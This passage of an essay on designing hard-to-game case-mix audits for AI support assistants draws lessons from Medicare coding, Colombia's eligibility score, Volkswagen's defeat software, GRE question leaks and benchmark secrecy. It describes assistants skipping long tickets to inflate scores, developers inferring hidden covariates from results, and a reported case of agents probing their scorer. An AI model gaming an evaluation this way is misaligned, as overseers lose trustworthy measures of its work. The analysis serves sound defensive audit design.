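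A uniform cut penalizes insurers that don't inflate their scores. In 2024, 16% of private enrollees were in plans that lost more from Medicare's cut than they had gained from extra recording. Eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare and kept most of the gain. An auditor who suspects that operators are mislabelling tickets would do better to check a sample of each operator's labels than to deduct the same amount from everyone.

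Changing a published formula also invites lobbying. The Week's *Medicare Advantage*, a digest of press coverage, reports that Medicare paused a further overhaul of the formula after the largest insurers pressed the government to drop it. Secrecy might have made it harder for the insurers to calculate what they would lose, but they would still have noticed lower payments.

Hospitals have responded to risk adjustment in a similar way. In 1989, New York State began collecting data on heart surgery to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for patients' conditions. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% in 1989 to about 17% in 1991. Patients' lungs are unlikely to have become that much worse in two years, but it is unclear from the increase alone how much was exaggeration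 and how much was hospitals finally recording a condition that now affected their results.

Such a change can noticeably improve a hospital's results. Suppose a formula predicts a death rate of 2% for patients without lung disease and 4% for patients with it. A hospital that operates on 1,000 people and records lung disease in 7% of them has 21.4 expected deaths. If it records the disease in 17% of the same people, it has 23.4. Its ratio of observed to expected deaths falls by about 9%, although no patient's treatment has changed.

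### Colombia's eligibility score

In the hospital and Medicare cases, the formula changed but was never secret. Colombia's formula stayed the same, but local officials learned it in the late 1990s. The government used household interviews to calculate a poverty score, and people below a certain score qualified for benefits such as subsidised health insurance. Local governments carried out the interviews, at first without knowing how the answers were turned into a score.

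Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold around the time that officials got the formula, with many more households just below the threshold than just above it. There is no reason to expect actual poverty to jump at that point, so the break is strong evidence that someone was adjusting the answers. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were using the benefits to win votes.

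The case supports secrecy more directly than Medicare Advantage does, but the evidence relies on timing. Other changes in the same years, such as officials' growing experience with the programme, could have contributed. Secrecy also hadn't kept politics out of the system before then. Camacho and Conover found that some local politicians had timed the interviews to suit elections, which they could do without knowing the formula.

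Disclosing the formula made cheating easier to do and to detect. An official who knows the formula can change just enough answers to get a household under the threshold, and many such changes produce a visible cluster of scores just below it. An official who is guessing has to change more answers or accept some failures, so the false scores are more spread out. Less bunching after a formula is hidden may therefore mean only that the cheating has become less precise.

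The Colombian officials changed records, so the case is better evidence for hiding feature weights when the audited party reports the features than for hiding the list of covariates when the records are trustworthy.

### Air monitors with a public schedule

An auditor that publishes what it measures can still choose whether to publish its measurement schedule. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors for particle pollution ran only once every six days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. Local governments had reason to care about the readings because areas that exceed the federal limits face stricter regulation.

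Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements, which cover both monitored and unmonitored days. In areas with monitors that run every sixth day, pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the days in between. Weather is unlikely to explain the difference because it doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and the working week is unlikely to explain it because the monitored day falls on a different weekday each cycle. The drop was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when areas were at greater risk of exceeding the limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments probably contributed to the drop.

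The effect is small on average. If pollution is 1.6% lower on one day in six, the monitors understate the overall average by about 1.3%. This is still good evidence that organisations will exploit a predictable check, because the unmonitored days provide the comparison that most audits lack.

Zou's study has no group of cities with random monitoring, so it can't show whether the air would be cleaner or dirtier without a published schedule. Dirtier air is possible. Suppose keeping the air clean for a day costs a city 1, a bad reading costs it 3, and one day in six is monitored. With a published schedule, the city cleans the air on monitored days. With a random schedule, a dirty day costs it only 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 on average, so it never cleans the air. A random schedule produces clean air every day only if a bad reading costs more than 6.

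The random schedule would give accurate readings even if it deterred no one, because the monitored days are a fair sample of all days if the city can't tell which ones count. Random covariates don't have this advantage. In the earlier ticket example, where an audit draws length as its covariate half the time, the assistant that attempts only short tickets averages 80% although its true success rate is 70%. Random monitoring days are closer to a forced-attempt sample, since both measure performance on cases the audited party didn't choose.

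A case-mix audit that announces its dates has the same flaw as the published schedule. If an auditor looks only at tickets from the first week of each quarter, an assistant can attempt every ticket that week and go back to declining the long ones afterwards. The auditor can avoid this by recording every ticket and choosing the weeks later.

### The tax agency's secret score

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a secret formula to help choose which tax returns to audit. The formula gives each return a DIF score, which estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. Staff then review high-scoring returns and decide which to examine. The IRS discloses that the score exists but doesn't publish the formula's features or their weights. It updates the formula partly by auditing a random sample of returns.

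If the weights were public, a taxpayer could work out how large a false deduction to claim without getting a suspicious score. Secrecy does little harm to honest taxpayers, because they can follow the published tax law without knowing the score.

The deterrent effect of the secrecy is much harder to measure. The formula is secret from all taxpayers, so there is no group who know it to compare with the rest. Even a steady rate of cheating over many years wouldn't show what the rate would be if the formula became public.

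The agency's estimates suggest that other checks matter a lot. For 2014–2016, it estimated that people misreported about 1% of income when an employer or similar payer both reported it to the IRS and withheld tax, and about 55% when nobody else reported it, as with much self-employment income. The score was secret in both cases. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, but secrecy didn't make up for the lack of an independent record. This fits the theory, in which a random draw can't deter selection on a feature the auditor can't measure.

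The tax score also has a different use from an audit covariate. It helps the tax agency choose whom to examine, while public rules determine how much tax a person owes. A case-mix auditor could separate these jobs in the same way, by publishing the formula for the adjusted score and using a secret score to choose which systems or tickets to examine more closely. Developers could then reproduce their adjusted scores without learning exactly what would prompt a closer look.

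This arrangement depends on the random sample of returns. If the IRS learned only from the returns its formula selected, it would never find the kinds of cheating the formula missed. A case-mix auditor with a secret score needs some randomly chosen tickets for the same reason.

### Undisclosed tests after the Volkswagen case

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The laboratory test followed a published pattern of speeds, and the software detected it from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, then turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

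A week later, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under other conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to encounter. An EPA official told reporters that the agency wouldn't describe the new tests to the companies. The emissions limits and the standard test stayed public.

In January 2017, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose software that affected emissions in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. The agency said its expanded testing had revealed the higher emissions. This shows that tests outside the published pattern can reveal problems that the standard test misses.

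The Fiat Chrysler case doesn't show that unpredictable tests deter cheating. The vehicles were from the 2014 to 2016 model years, so the company had designed most of them before the EPA announced the tests. Cleaner cars in later years would also be weak evidence of deterrence, because Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, which could also have deterred carmakers from cheating. All carmakers faced the new tests and the threat of similar penalties at once, so there is no comparison group.

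Secrecy may not have been the most important part of the new tests. The Volkswagen case began when researchers tested cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. They didn't need a secret test pattern, because a car in normal traffic has no test to recognise. An auditor can get much of the same benefit by drawing its forced-attempt sample from live tickets and making sure that nothing marks them as part of an audit. Even if the assistant has information about the sample's existence and size, it can't behave better only on those tickets, because it can't pick them out.

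## Lessons from test security

Examiners publish a syllabus so that candidates know what to learn, but keep the questions secret until the day of the test so that skipping part of the syllabus is risky, as Bentham wanted for his civil-service exams. An auditor who publishes the pool of covariates but keeps secret which ones are drawn is doing the same thing. Examiners have learned from several leaks what this arrangement requires.

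### Item pools and exposure limits

Testing companies call a question an item and the stock of questions for a test an item pool. Many people take the same form of a paper test at once, and the company can then switch to another form. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), a report from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, notes that paper tests usually limit exposure through rules on reusing forms and on how often a candidate may retake the test.

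A computerized test that runs almost every day needs a different safeguard, especially if it is adaptive, meaning that the program chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. To measure ability most precisely, the program would choose the question that is most informative for someone of the candidate's estimated ability. But every candidate starts with the same estimate, so everyone would get the same first question and one of two possible second questions. *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation*, a technical bulletin on the US military's enlistment test, describes an early fix in which the program chose the first question at random from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on. This made the sequence harder to predict but still overused the best questions.

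The military test then adopted the Sympson–Hetter method, which limits how often each question appears. Every question gets a number K between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the program shows the question after selecting it. The developers find these numbers by simulation:

1. Set a ceiling r on the share of candidates who may see any one question.
2. Rank the questions by how informative they are at each level of ability.
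3. Start with K = 1 for every question.
4. Give the test to a large group of simulated candidates. When the program selects a question, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shows the question if the number is no greater than K. Otherwise it sets the question aside for that candidate and tries the next best.
5. Record the share of candidates for whom the program selected each question, P(S), and the share to whom it showed the question, P(A).
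6. If P(S) is above r, set K = r ÷ P(S). Otherwise set K = 1.
7. Check that at least as many questions have K = 1 as the test has questions, and raise the largest values to 1 if not, so that no candidate runs out.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until the highest P(A) settles just above r.

If the ceiling is one-third and the program selects a question for 80% of candidates, K becomes 0.42. The process has to be repeated because holding back the popular questions makes the program select others more often. In the simulations for the arithmetic test, the share of candidates who received the most-used question fell from 100% in the first round to 56% in the second and 40% in the third, then settled at around 36%. Among candidates of average ability, precision fell very slightly for arithmetic and more noticeably for reading.

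A ceiling also implies a minimum pool size. If each candidate answers 15 questions and no question may go to more than a third of candidates, the pool needs at least 45 questions.

Later methods control question exposure better than Sympson–Hetter. *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009) ranked it last of three at this task, although all three gave almost equally precise scores. In *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden and Choi refine a method that makes questions ineligible at random and updates the odds automatically.

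An auditor shouldn't copy the ceiling itself. Examiners limit the use of their most informative questions because each use gives someone a chance to memorize them. But an auditor needs to check the most informative covariates more often, because they are the ones most worth selecting on. In the earlier example with one feature worth 20 points and nine worth 5, a penalty of 25 points was enough because the large feature had a 47% chance of inclusion. With a ceiling of one-third on that chance, the penalty would have to exceed 40 points.

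### The GRE in 1994

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admissions, moved to computers in 1993. In December 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan told ETS that 20 of its employees had each taken the test once and remembered what they could. Together they recalled 70% to 80% of the questions, according to *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1994).

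If every question had the same chance of appearing and being remembered, each employee had to remember only about 7% of the pool for 20 of them to collect three-quarters of it. Halving that share would have cut the total to about half the pool, but Kaplan could have made up the difference by sending 40 people. Exposure control therefore slows down an organised group but can't stop it. One of ETS's own test designers had made the same point, according to court papers described in FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*.

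FairTest is a campaign group and a long-standing critic of ETS, but its account of the pools comes from those court papers. ETS used a single pool from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second for the next three months. It meanwhile told New York legislators that it was using many pools at once, and nobody outside ETS could check this because the pools were secret.

ETS suspended the computer test for a week. It then cut the number of weeks in which candidates could take it by nearly 70% over the following six months, as The Dartmouth reported in *Computerized GRE halted* (1995). ETS denied that candidates could have cheated by memorizing questions, but The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports that it also promised more pools and hundreds of extra questions. ETS also sued Kaplan, which agreed in 1998 to pay $150,000 and not to do it again.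 Viadero's *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (1998) puts the number of test-takers at 22.

None of this solved the problem. A few years later, candidates in China, South Korea and Taiwan posted remembered questions on websites. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reports that an unknown number of others used them to raise their verbal scores dramatically. ETS was still reusing questions and giving the test six days a week.

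A leaked covariate pool would do much less damage than a leaked pool of test questions. Someone who sees a GRE question in advance can look up the answer, but a developer who learns that ticket length is in the pool learns only that selecting tickets by length is risky, which is what the auditor wants developers to think.

### New York's disclosure law

A 1979 New York law requires testing companies to publish tests after using them. A company must file the scored questions, the answers and the scoring rules with the state within 30 days of releasing the results, and candidates can get a copy of their own test. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, also requires companies to keep a public file of complaints about disclosed questions and the companies' replies. According to Education Week (1991), the law led the organisations behind the SAT and the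 ACT, the two main college admission tests, to adopt disclosure nationwide.

A company can't reuse a disclosed test. This is a much bigger problem for a small test than for one that hundreds of thousands of people take, where the fees pay for new questions. The College Board, which runs the SAT, warned that the law would make it impossible to keep offering its Hebrew test and other low-volume exams in New York, as JTA's *New York State Law to Benefit College Bound Jewish Students* reports. The Board later argued that keeping some tests confidential would allow more test dates (Education Week, 1990).

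The legislature has since made many exceptions. For tests with fewer than 2,000 candidates a year in the state, companies need to disclose only one form every three years, and for the medical school admission test, one every four years. For computerized tests, the legislature required companies to file the pool they were using on 1 December 1994, the same month that Kaplan went to ETS. Over the next three years they had to file only part of a pool each year, equivalent to one paper form in the first year, two in the second and six in the third.

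Publishing test questions after use lets outsiders find bad ones without telling candidates what is coming, provided that the testing company can afford to write replacements. An auditor can likewise reveal each draw of covariates after the audit. This does almost no harm if the draws are random, since seeing one doesn't help anyone predict the next, but a fixed secret list can't be used again once it has been revealed.

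### Audit tests in schools

Schools under pressure to raise scores can teach what the test covers and neglect the rest. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, calls this reallocation and distinguishes it from coaching, which exploits incidental details of a test. A coached pupil might memorize that triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5 have a right angle instead of learning Pythagoras's theorem. Reallocation is closer to selecting on an unaudited cue, because every part of the measurement can be correct while the total is misleading. The pupils are good at the tested topics, just as the assistant does solve 90% of short tickets.

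To find out how much of a gain is real, researchers compare it with results on an audit test, a second test that covers similar material but that nobody has prepared for. The first such study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991), took place in a large, poor urban school district that had changed its test after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

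The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the national average for pupils in the spring of third grade and 0.1 is about a month of schooling. The figures are for the median school.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell to 3.7 when the new test arrived and recovered to 4.3 by 1990. The published results were back where they started, but on the old test the schools were four months behind their 1986 level. After an adjustment for the old test's outdated national averages, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months. Five of the 36 schools did at least a full year worse on the old test than on the new one.

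In reading, by contrast, scores dropped by eight months when the new test came in and hardly recovered, and in 1990 the median school did about as well on the old test as on the new one. Schools had gained little on the new reading test, so the old test could reveal little inflation. The fall from the 1986 level is still consistent with earlier scores having depended on preparation specific to the old test.

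Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, which would also produce a gap. Koretz and colleagues checked this by giving some pupils another version of the new test a few weeks after the real one. The results agreed to within a month of schooling. The schools' minority enrolment barely changed on average, so it couldn't explain the overall fall either.

A stronger objection comes from Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, which argues that pupils should be expected to improve faster on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a generic one. A gap in gains can therefore come from teaching what the state asked for. In *Two Watches* (2026), reardon, Ho and Min found that state test scores rose faster than scores on the federal government's low-stakes national assessment between 2009 and 2024, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Their possible explanations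 include differences in content, teaching to the test, selective testing of students and cheating.

*“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* gives more direct evidence that predictability matters. It examined individual questions from three states' tests and found that pupils did better on skills that had made up a larger share of earlier tests. The tests had emphasised some skills and left others out year after year, much as an auditor might adjust for the same two features every time.

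A forced-attempt sample is the most direct audit test for an AI system, but another test takes less work. An auditor who keeps the tickets can recompute last year's adjusted score with features that nobody was adjusting for at the time. If the assistant's score falls from 90% to 70% when the auditor adds length to the adjustment, the auditor has found the problem without running anything again. Schools can't use this test because examiners can't find out how last year's pupils would have answered a question they never saw.

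### What each score gives away

A hidden test can also leak through its results, even if nobody sees a question. This is a familiar problem on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on one part of the test data. The site keeps another part for the final ranking.

Suppose the public part consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A participant submits 100 sheets of random answers, reverses the answers on any sheet that scores below 50%, and combines all 100 by majority vote. Each sheet is then slightly better than chance on those questions, so the combined sheet gets about 60% of them right. The participant has learned something about the hidden answers from the scores alone, but the combined sheet would still get 50% on new questions.

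*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed limiting this by revealing less. Its leaderboard shows a participant's best score so far and updates it only when a new submission beats it by more than a set step. The new score is rounded to the nearest step. With a step of 5 points, fewer than one in a thousand of the random sheets above would beat a score of 50% by enough to change the leaderboard, so the participant would learn almost nothing from them. Another version of the Ladder uses a significance test to set the step. The paper proves a bound on how far the best reported score can differ from the true one. The bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions and halves when the test has eight times as many questions.

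In practice, leaderboards seem to leak fairly little. Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public data. Most participants were presumably trying to build good models, not attack the leaderboard, so this is better evidence about ordinary use than about deliberate attempts to extract answers.

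Neither result helps an auditor with secret covariates much. The Ladder stops people from profiting from chance, but the gain from an unaudited cue isn't due to chance. If the hidden list omitted length, the Ladder would correctly report a switch to short tickets as a significant improvement. If the list included length, an unchanged score after the switch would still reveal that. The Kaggle study has the same limit because its public and final rankings used the same scoring rule, and an assistant that games a fixed adjustment will keep its high score on any number of new tickets.

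A developer can test several features at once. Suppose an audit adjusts for two of four features, and selecting on them adds 2, 4, 8 and 16 points respectively. An assistant that would score 60% without selection selects on all four. Adjusting for two features removes the points gained from them, and every possible pair leaves a different score, so the developer can tell from the score which pair the audit used.

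| Hidden pair, by value | Adjusted score | Score to the nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 84% | 80% |
| 2 and 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 and 8 | 78% | 80% |
| 2 and 16 | 72% | 70% |
| 4 and 16 | 70% | 70% |
| 8 and 16 | 66% | 70% |

If the scores are exact, the developer can work out the whole list from one audit. On 500 attempted tickets, chance moves the score by about two points, so the developer might need a few tries to tell neighbouring pairs apart. Rounding scores to the nearest 10 hides most of the list, but the developer can still tell whether the audit includes the feature worth 16 points, which is what they most want to know.

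If the developer trains the assistant on its audit results, the developer doesn't have to work out which features are on the hidden list. When the same two of ten features are on the list every time, the assistant learns to select on the other eight, just as it would if the list were published.

With fresh draws, the assistant learns only the average reward for selecting on each feature. A large enough penalty then steers it away from selecting on any of the ten, provided the developer includes the penalty in the training reward.

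A developer can learn the odds only slowly from past draws. Estimating an inclusion probability of 0.2 to within about 0.1 would require the draws from about 64 audits, or 16 years of quarterly audits. This is another reason for the auditor to publish the odds.

The auditor must also limit retries. If a developer can request a new draw whenever it dislikes its score and keep the best result, the chance that every draw includes length is below 1% after three attempts. If it can submit repeatedly under the same draw, it can work out what the draw contains. Allowing one official score per draw prevents both problems, and serves the same purpose as limits on retaking an exam.

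### Private sets in AI benchmarks

AI developers train their models on text from the internet, so a public test can end up in the training data without anyone intending to cheat. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified programming problems. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Keeping the problems private would have helped keep them out of the training data, but it would also have made the faulty tests harder for outsiders to notice.

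ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks, divides its tasks into three sets by level of secrecy. Anyone can practise on the public set. The foundation uses a semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers, where they could leak. It reserves the private set for competition entries that run without internet access. In its technical report on the 2024 competition, ARC Prize warned that each leaderboard score could still reveal a little about the private tasks, and that participants had by then received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks.

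MLCommons, an industry consortium, takes a similar approach with AILuminate, its benchmark of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. It publishes the hazard categories and a set of practice prompts but keeps the official test prompts secret. It reports the overall result as one of five grades, from poor to excellent, which reveals much less than a percentage would.

These arrangements all assume that the system can't access the hidden material. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a July security incident seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked, so an auditor should keep a secret draw well out of the audited system's reach.

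### Where covariates differ from test questions

A large test can have hundreds or thousands of questions in its pool, but the ticket audit has only ten features, and a developer can try them one by one. It may not even need to, because the auditor wants features that predict success, and the developer can identify those from its own records. If the auditor takes the two best predictors, a developer that ranks the features the same way will know which two were chosen, even without a leak.

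Covariates also can't be replaced the way test questions can. If an algebra question leaks, the examiner can write another that tests the same skill. Ticket length, however, still predicts which tickets are easy after the auditor's use of it leaks, so dropping it from the audit would make it safe again for an assistant to select tickets by length. Counting characters instead of words wouldn't help, because tickets with few words also tend to have few characters. A covariate pool therefore has to work even when everybody knows what is in it.

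The auditor can still add to the pool by borrowing a method from the military test. Each adaptive section includes one unscored experimental question, placed second, third or fourth at random so that nobody can tell which it is. The developers use the answers to measure the question's difficulty before they start scoring it. An auditor could similarly record a new feature for a few audits without adjusting for it, and work out its reference success rates while systems have no reason to react to it. As with a hidden draw, the auditor would have to extract the feature from the raw tickets without the operators' help.

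The biggest difference is that an exam doesn't usually let candidates choose their questions. The military test doesn't allow skipping, because the program uses each answer to choose the next question. But some people run out of time, and here the test's developers found a version of the case-mix problem. The scoring method pulls scores on short tests towards the average, so a weak candidate could have answered one or two questions, stopped, and scored close to average. The developers therefore give an unfinished test the score that the candidate would get on average by guessing the remaining answers at random. Support tickets have no natural guessing rate, so the right penalty for declining one is harder to set.

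A forced-attempt sample takes away the choice in the same way, and the methods of exam security carry over well to it. New tickets arrive every day, so the auditor can use different ones in each sample, and a developer gains nothing by memorizing last month's.

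## Keeping an unpredictable audit open to checking

If an auditor never reveals the covariates, developers and anyone else who wants to check the result can't examine them or dispute the choice. By contrast, candidates who doubt an exam mark can sometimes see the questions afterwards and argue about them.

### What disclosure protects

A developer can contest a score properly only if it can see how the auditor calculated it. Suppose someone at the audit office enters 60% instead of 50% as the reference success rate for long tickets. An assistant that attempts every ticket then has an expected rate of 75% and an adjusted score of about 65%, when the correct score is 70%. A developer could find the mistake in minutes if it had the formula and the reference rates, but otherwise it would know only that the score seems low.

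Errors like this do happen. The US State Department runs a yearly lottery for 50,000 permanent-residence visas, and its 2012 lottery first reported wrong results because of programming errors and lax management. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), who use the lottery as a case study in *Accountable Algorithms*, add that some applicants suspect the government of favouring certain people, and that this suspicion can expose winners to reprisals. Even an honest lottery is open to this suspicion if nobody can check it.

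Outside researchers also need to know the adjustment method. If one assistant scores 90% and another 80%, researchers can't tell whether the gap comes from the assistants or from the adjustment unless they can rerun the calculation.

Disclosure also restrains the auditor. With ten features and two in each audit, there are 45 possible pairs. If only length predicts success, the assistant that attempts only short tickets scores 70% under the nine pairs that include length and 90% under the other 36. With a pass mark of 85%, an auditor who picks the pair after seeing the data can decide whether the assistant passes. Saying the pair was chosen at random doesn't rule this out, because any pair could have come up by chance. Kroll and colleagues point out that an operator can rerun a computer's random choice until it gives the result they want. An auditor who wanted a pair that includes length would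 need five tries on average.

### The legal argument about gaming

Legal scholars have mostly discussed the gaming of decisions about people, such as loans and police searches. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, list the ways people manipulate such decisions and the ways decision-makers respond. The responses include revealing less about the rule, adding randomness, changing the rule often, and relying on features that people can't easily change.

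The main argument for opacity in their article is about accuracy. As people exploit the gap between a measurement and the quality it stands for, the measurement becomes less predictive. In the extreme, it reflects little except people's willingness to game, and those who don't game end up subsidising those who do. In the field experiment in Kenya, disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%, which suggests that this concern is real.

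Bambauer and Zarsky don't recommend secrecy in general, though. They aim to describe the trade-offs between accuracy, autonomy, fairness and efficiency without ranking them, and they doubt that any response can fully restore the accuracy a rule would have without gaming. Frequent changes, for example, make gaming take more work, which favours whoever has the resources to keep working out the new rule. A large AI company with many products in the audit would probably work out a rotated list of covariates sooner than a small company would.

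Some decision-makers can't use secrecy. American police have to document and explain their grounds for every arrest and for most stops and searches, and the Constitution also bars them from using random searches to confuse criminals. One set of guidelines told highway officers to look for drivers with a single key on the keychain, fast-food bags and an air freshener, all supposed signs of a drug courier. Couriers who learn this can add keys and clean the car. Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that the police can respond by using evidence that is harder to avoid, such as the smell of the drugs. Auditors can do something similar if they have the resources to measure more features.

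*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that governments and companies cite gaming as a reason for secrecy far too readily. In one example, a Baltimore County police spokesperson refused to disclose even the legal requirements for using phone trackers, because they might reveal how the police use the equipment. Cofone and Strandburg think harmful gaming occurs only when several conditions are met, and that often at least one is missing. They wrote about people who alter their own features, so applying these conditions to a developer that selects inputs is an inference.

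| Condition for harmful gaming | In a case-mix audit with a short published list |
|---|---|
| People can act on the feature | The assistant can decline tickets by any feature it can detect |
| Acting on it is worth the cost | Declining costs volume, but may cost little if the minimum attempt rate is low |
| People don't have to change many features together | One good cue is enough |
| Disclosure tells people something they couldn't guess | Developers can guess that length matters, but not whether the audit adjusts for it |
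| The response makes the decision worse | Skipping long tickets raises the score without improving the assistant |

The last condition is often missing in lending. A borrower who starts paying debts on time to improve her credit score probably becomes a better borrower, but an assistant that learns to skip long tickets doesn't get better at support. So by Cofone and Strandburg's test, the worry about gaming seems sound for a short published list of covariates.

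Their practical advice needs some adjustment for the same reason. They recommend partial disclosure, such as publishing the features without their weights, and cite Canadian banks that disclose how they assess mortgage risk. In a case-mix audit, hiding the weights would achieve almost nothing, because a developer who knows that the two covariates are topic and language can safely select on length, whatever the weights are.

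But Cofone and Strandburg's more general point, that an institution should work out which information makes gaming possible, applies well to random audits. In a random audit, that information is the current draw, so the pool, the odds, the penalty and the reference rates can all be public from the start.

Cofone and Strandburg also warn that decision-makers have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. Hiding a weak rule may be cheaper for an institution than building one that is harder to game. An auditor who keeps a list of two covariates secret similarly avoids paying to label the other eight and being criticized for leaving them out.

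### What existing AI audit rules ask for

Rules on AI audits tend to require results and a description of the method, but little detail on statistical adjustment. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish a summary of an independent bias audit, including the source of the data and the selection rates for different groups. The city's rules define the groups by sex, race and ethnicity, so the auditor cannot choose the categories and keep them secret. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must publish reports of their yearly independent audits but may remove confidential information. Once the relevant duties apply, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

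None of these rules specifies how to adjust a score for case mix, so they don't settle whether an auditor may keep covariates secret. Disclosing the covariates a few months late seems much easier to reconcile with a duty to describe the method than keeping them secret permanently. It also fits CMS's norm for quality measures, because the whole method eventually becomes public.

### Secret, random and after-the-fact metrics

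*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) compares three ways of making a metric harder to game. The evaluator can keep the metric secret, leave part of it to chance, or choose it after people have acted.

Secrecy works best when people, such as developers of support assistants, understand the goal but not how it is measured. Secrecy becomes less effective as people collect rewards and infer what earned them, so Manheim thinks secret metrics are more useful if the evaluator changes them after one use. He also warns that the people running the system may cheat if others judge them by the results or offer them something in return.

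Choosing the metric afterwards lets an auditor look for gaming first, but a developer could reasonably complain that the auditor searched for a feature that would lower the developer's score. Manheim suggests limiting the evaluator's freedom, for instance by letting it only include or drop parts of a metric it published beforehand, or by having an uninvolved third party decide. The delay also makes the feedback less useful for learning.

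Randomness makes gaming less rewarding on average, but it also weakens the link between good work and reward, and people may see it as unfair. Manheim notes that it combines well with choosing the metric after the fact. If the evaluator specifies the random procedure in advance, nobody can accuse the evaluator of picking a metric for its own benefit.

Manheim's article is a guide to design and doesn't measure how much any of these methods reduces gaming. It is still useful to an auditor because the weaknesses he describes differ by method, and setting the procedure in advance but making a random choice late avoids several of them, although chance still affects the score.

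### Why scores from different draws aren't comparable

Suppose ticket length is the only feature that predicts success, and each audit has a 0.2 chance of including it. The assistant that attempts only short tickets scores 70% when the audit includes length and 90% when it doesn't. Its average score is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 90 = 86%, with a standard deviation of 20 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 8 points.

All of that variation comes from the draw. Auditing more tickets doesn't reduce it, because a larger sample reduces only the error from sampling tickets. The chance that exactly one of two successive audits includes length is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, so the score moves by 20 points in about a third of quarter-to-quarter comparisons even though the assistant hasn't changed.

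Averaging over many audits reduces the score's random error but not its bias. After 16 quarterly audits, which take four years, the average has a standard error of 2 points, but it settles around 86%, while the assistant's true success rate is 70%.

Rankings also become less reliable. Suppose a rival attempts every ticket and solves 95% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones, so it scores 80% under any draw. It is clearly the better assistant, but in four audits out of five it ranks below the one that skips long tickets.

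The draw can also raise or lower honest developers' scores. For example, suppose two equally skilled assistants attempt every ticket, but 60% of one assistant's tickets are short and only 40% of the other's are. They score 74% and 66% when the draw leaves out length, and 70% each when it includes length. Using the same draw for every system in a round gives competitors the same adjustment, but it doesn't remove the unfairness or make this year's scores comparable with last year's.

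One remedy is a fixed public core of covariates that every audit includes. The auditor then publishes two scores. The first adjusts only for the core, so people can compare it from year to year. The second also adjusts for the features drawn at random. The core should contain the features that predict success best. In the earlier pool, one feature was worth 20 points and nine were worth 5 points each. If the core includes the large feature, the second score of a system that selects on one small feature varies by only 5 points.

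The core uses up part of the labeling budget. If the auditor can label two features per audit and length takes one place, each of the nine small features has a one-in-nine chance of being included. The penalty must then exceed 5 × 8 = 40 points to deter selection on them, compared with 25 points under the best odds for the same pool. An auditor with a weak penalty therefore has to choose between keeping scores comparable and deterring selection on the small features.

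The other remedy is to publish the results for every possible draw once the audit is over. For the assistant that attempts only short tickets, readers would see nine scores of 70% and 36 scores of 90%, and could easily see that the nine lower scores all come from draws that include length. They could also see whether the official draw was lucky or unlucky for a developer, and compare any two audits under the same pair of features.

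The auditor can calculate all 45 scores by labeling all ten features on a small random sample of the attempted tickets. If it had to label every ticket, it could simply adjust for all ten features and would have no reason to draw covariates. The observed success rate still comes from every attempted ticket, and the sample is needed only to estimate their mix. If half the attempted tickets are short, a sample of 100 gives the expected success rate to within about two points (one standard error). That is accurate enough to detect a 20-point difference, but not a 3-point one.

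### Committing to a secret draw

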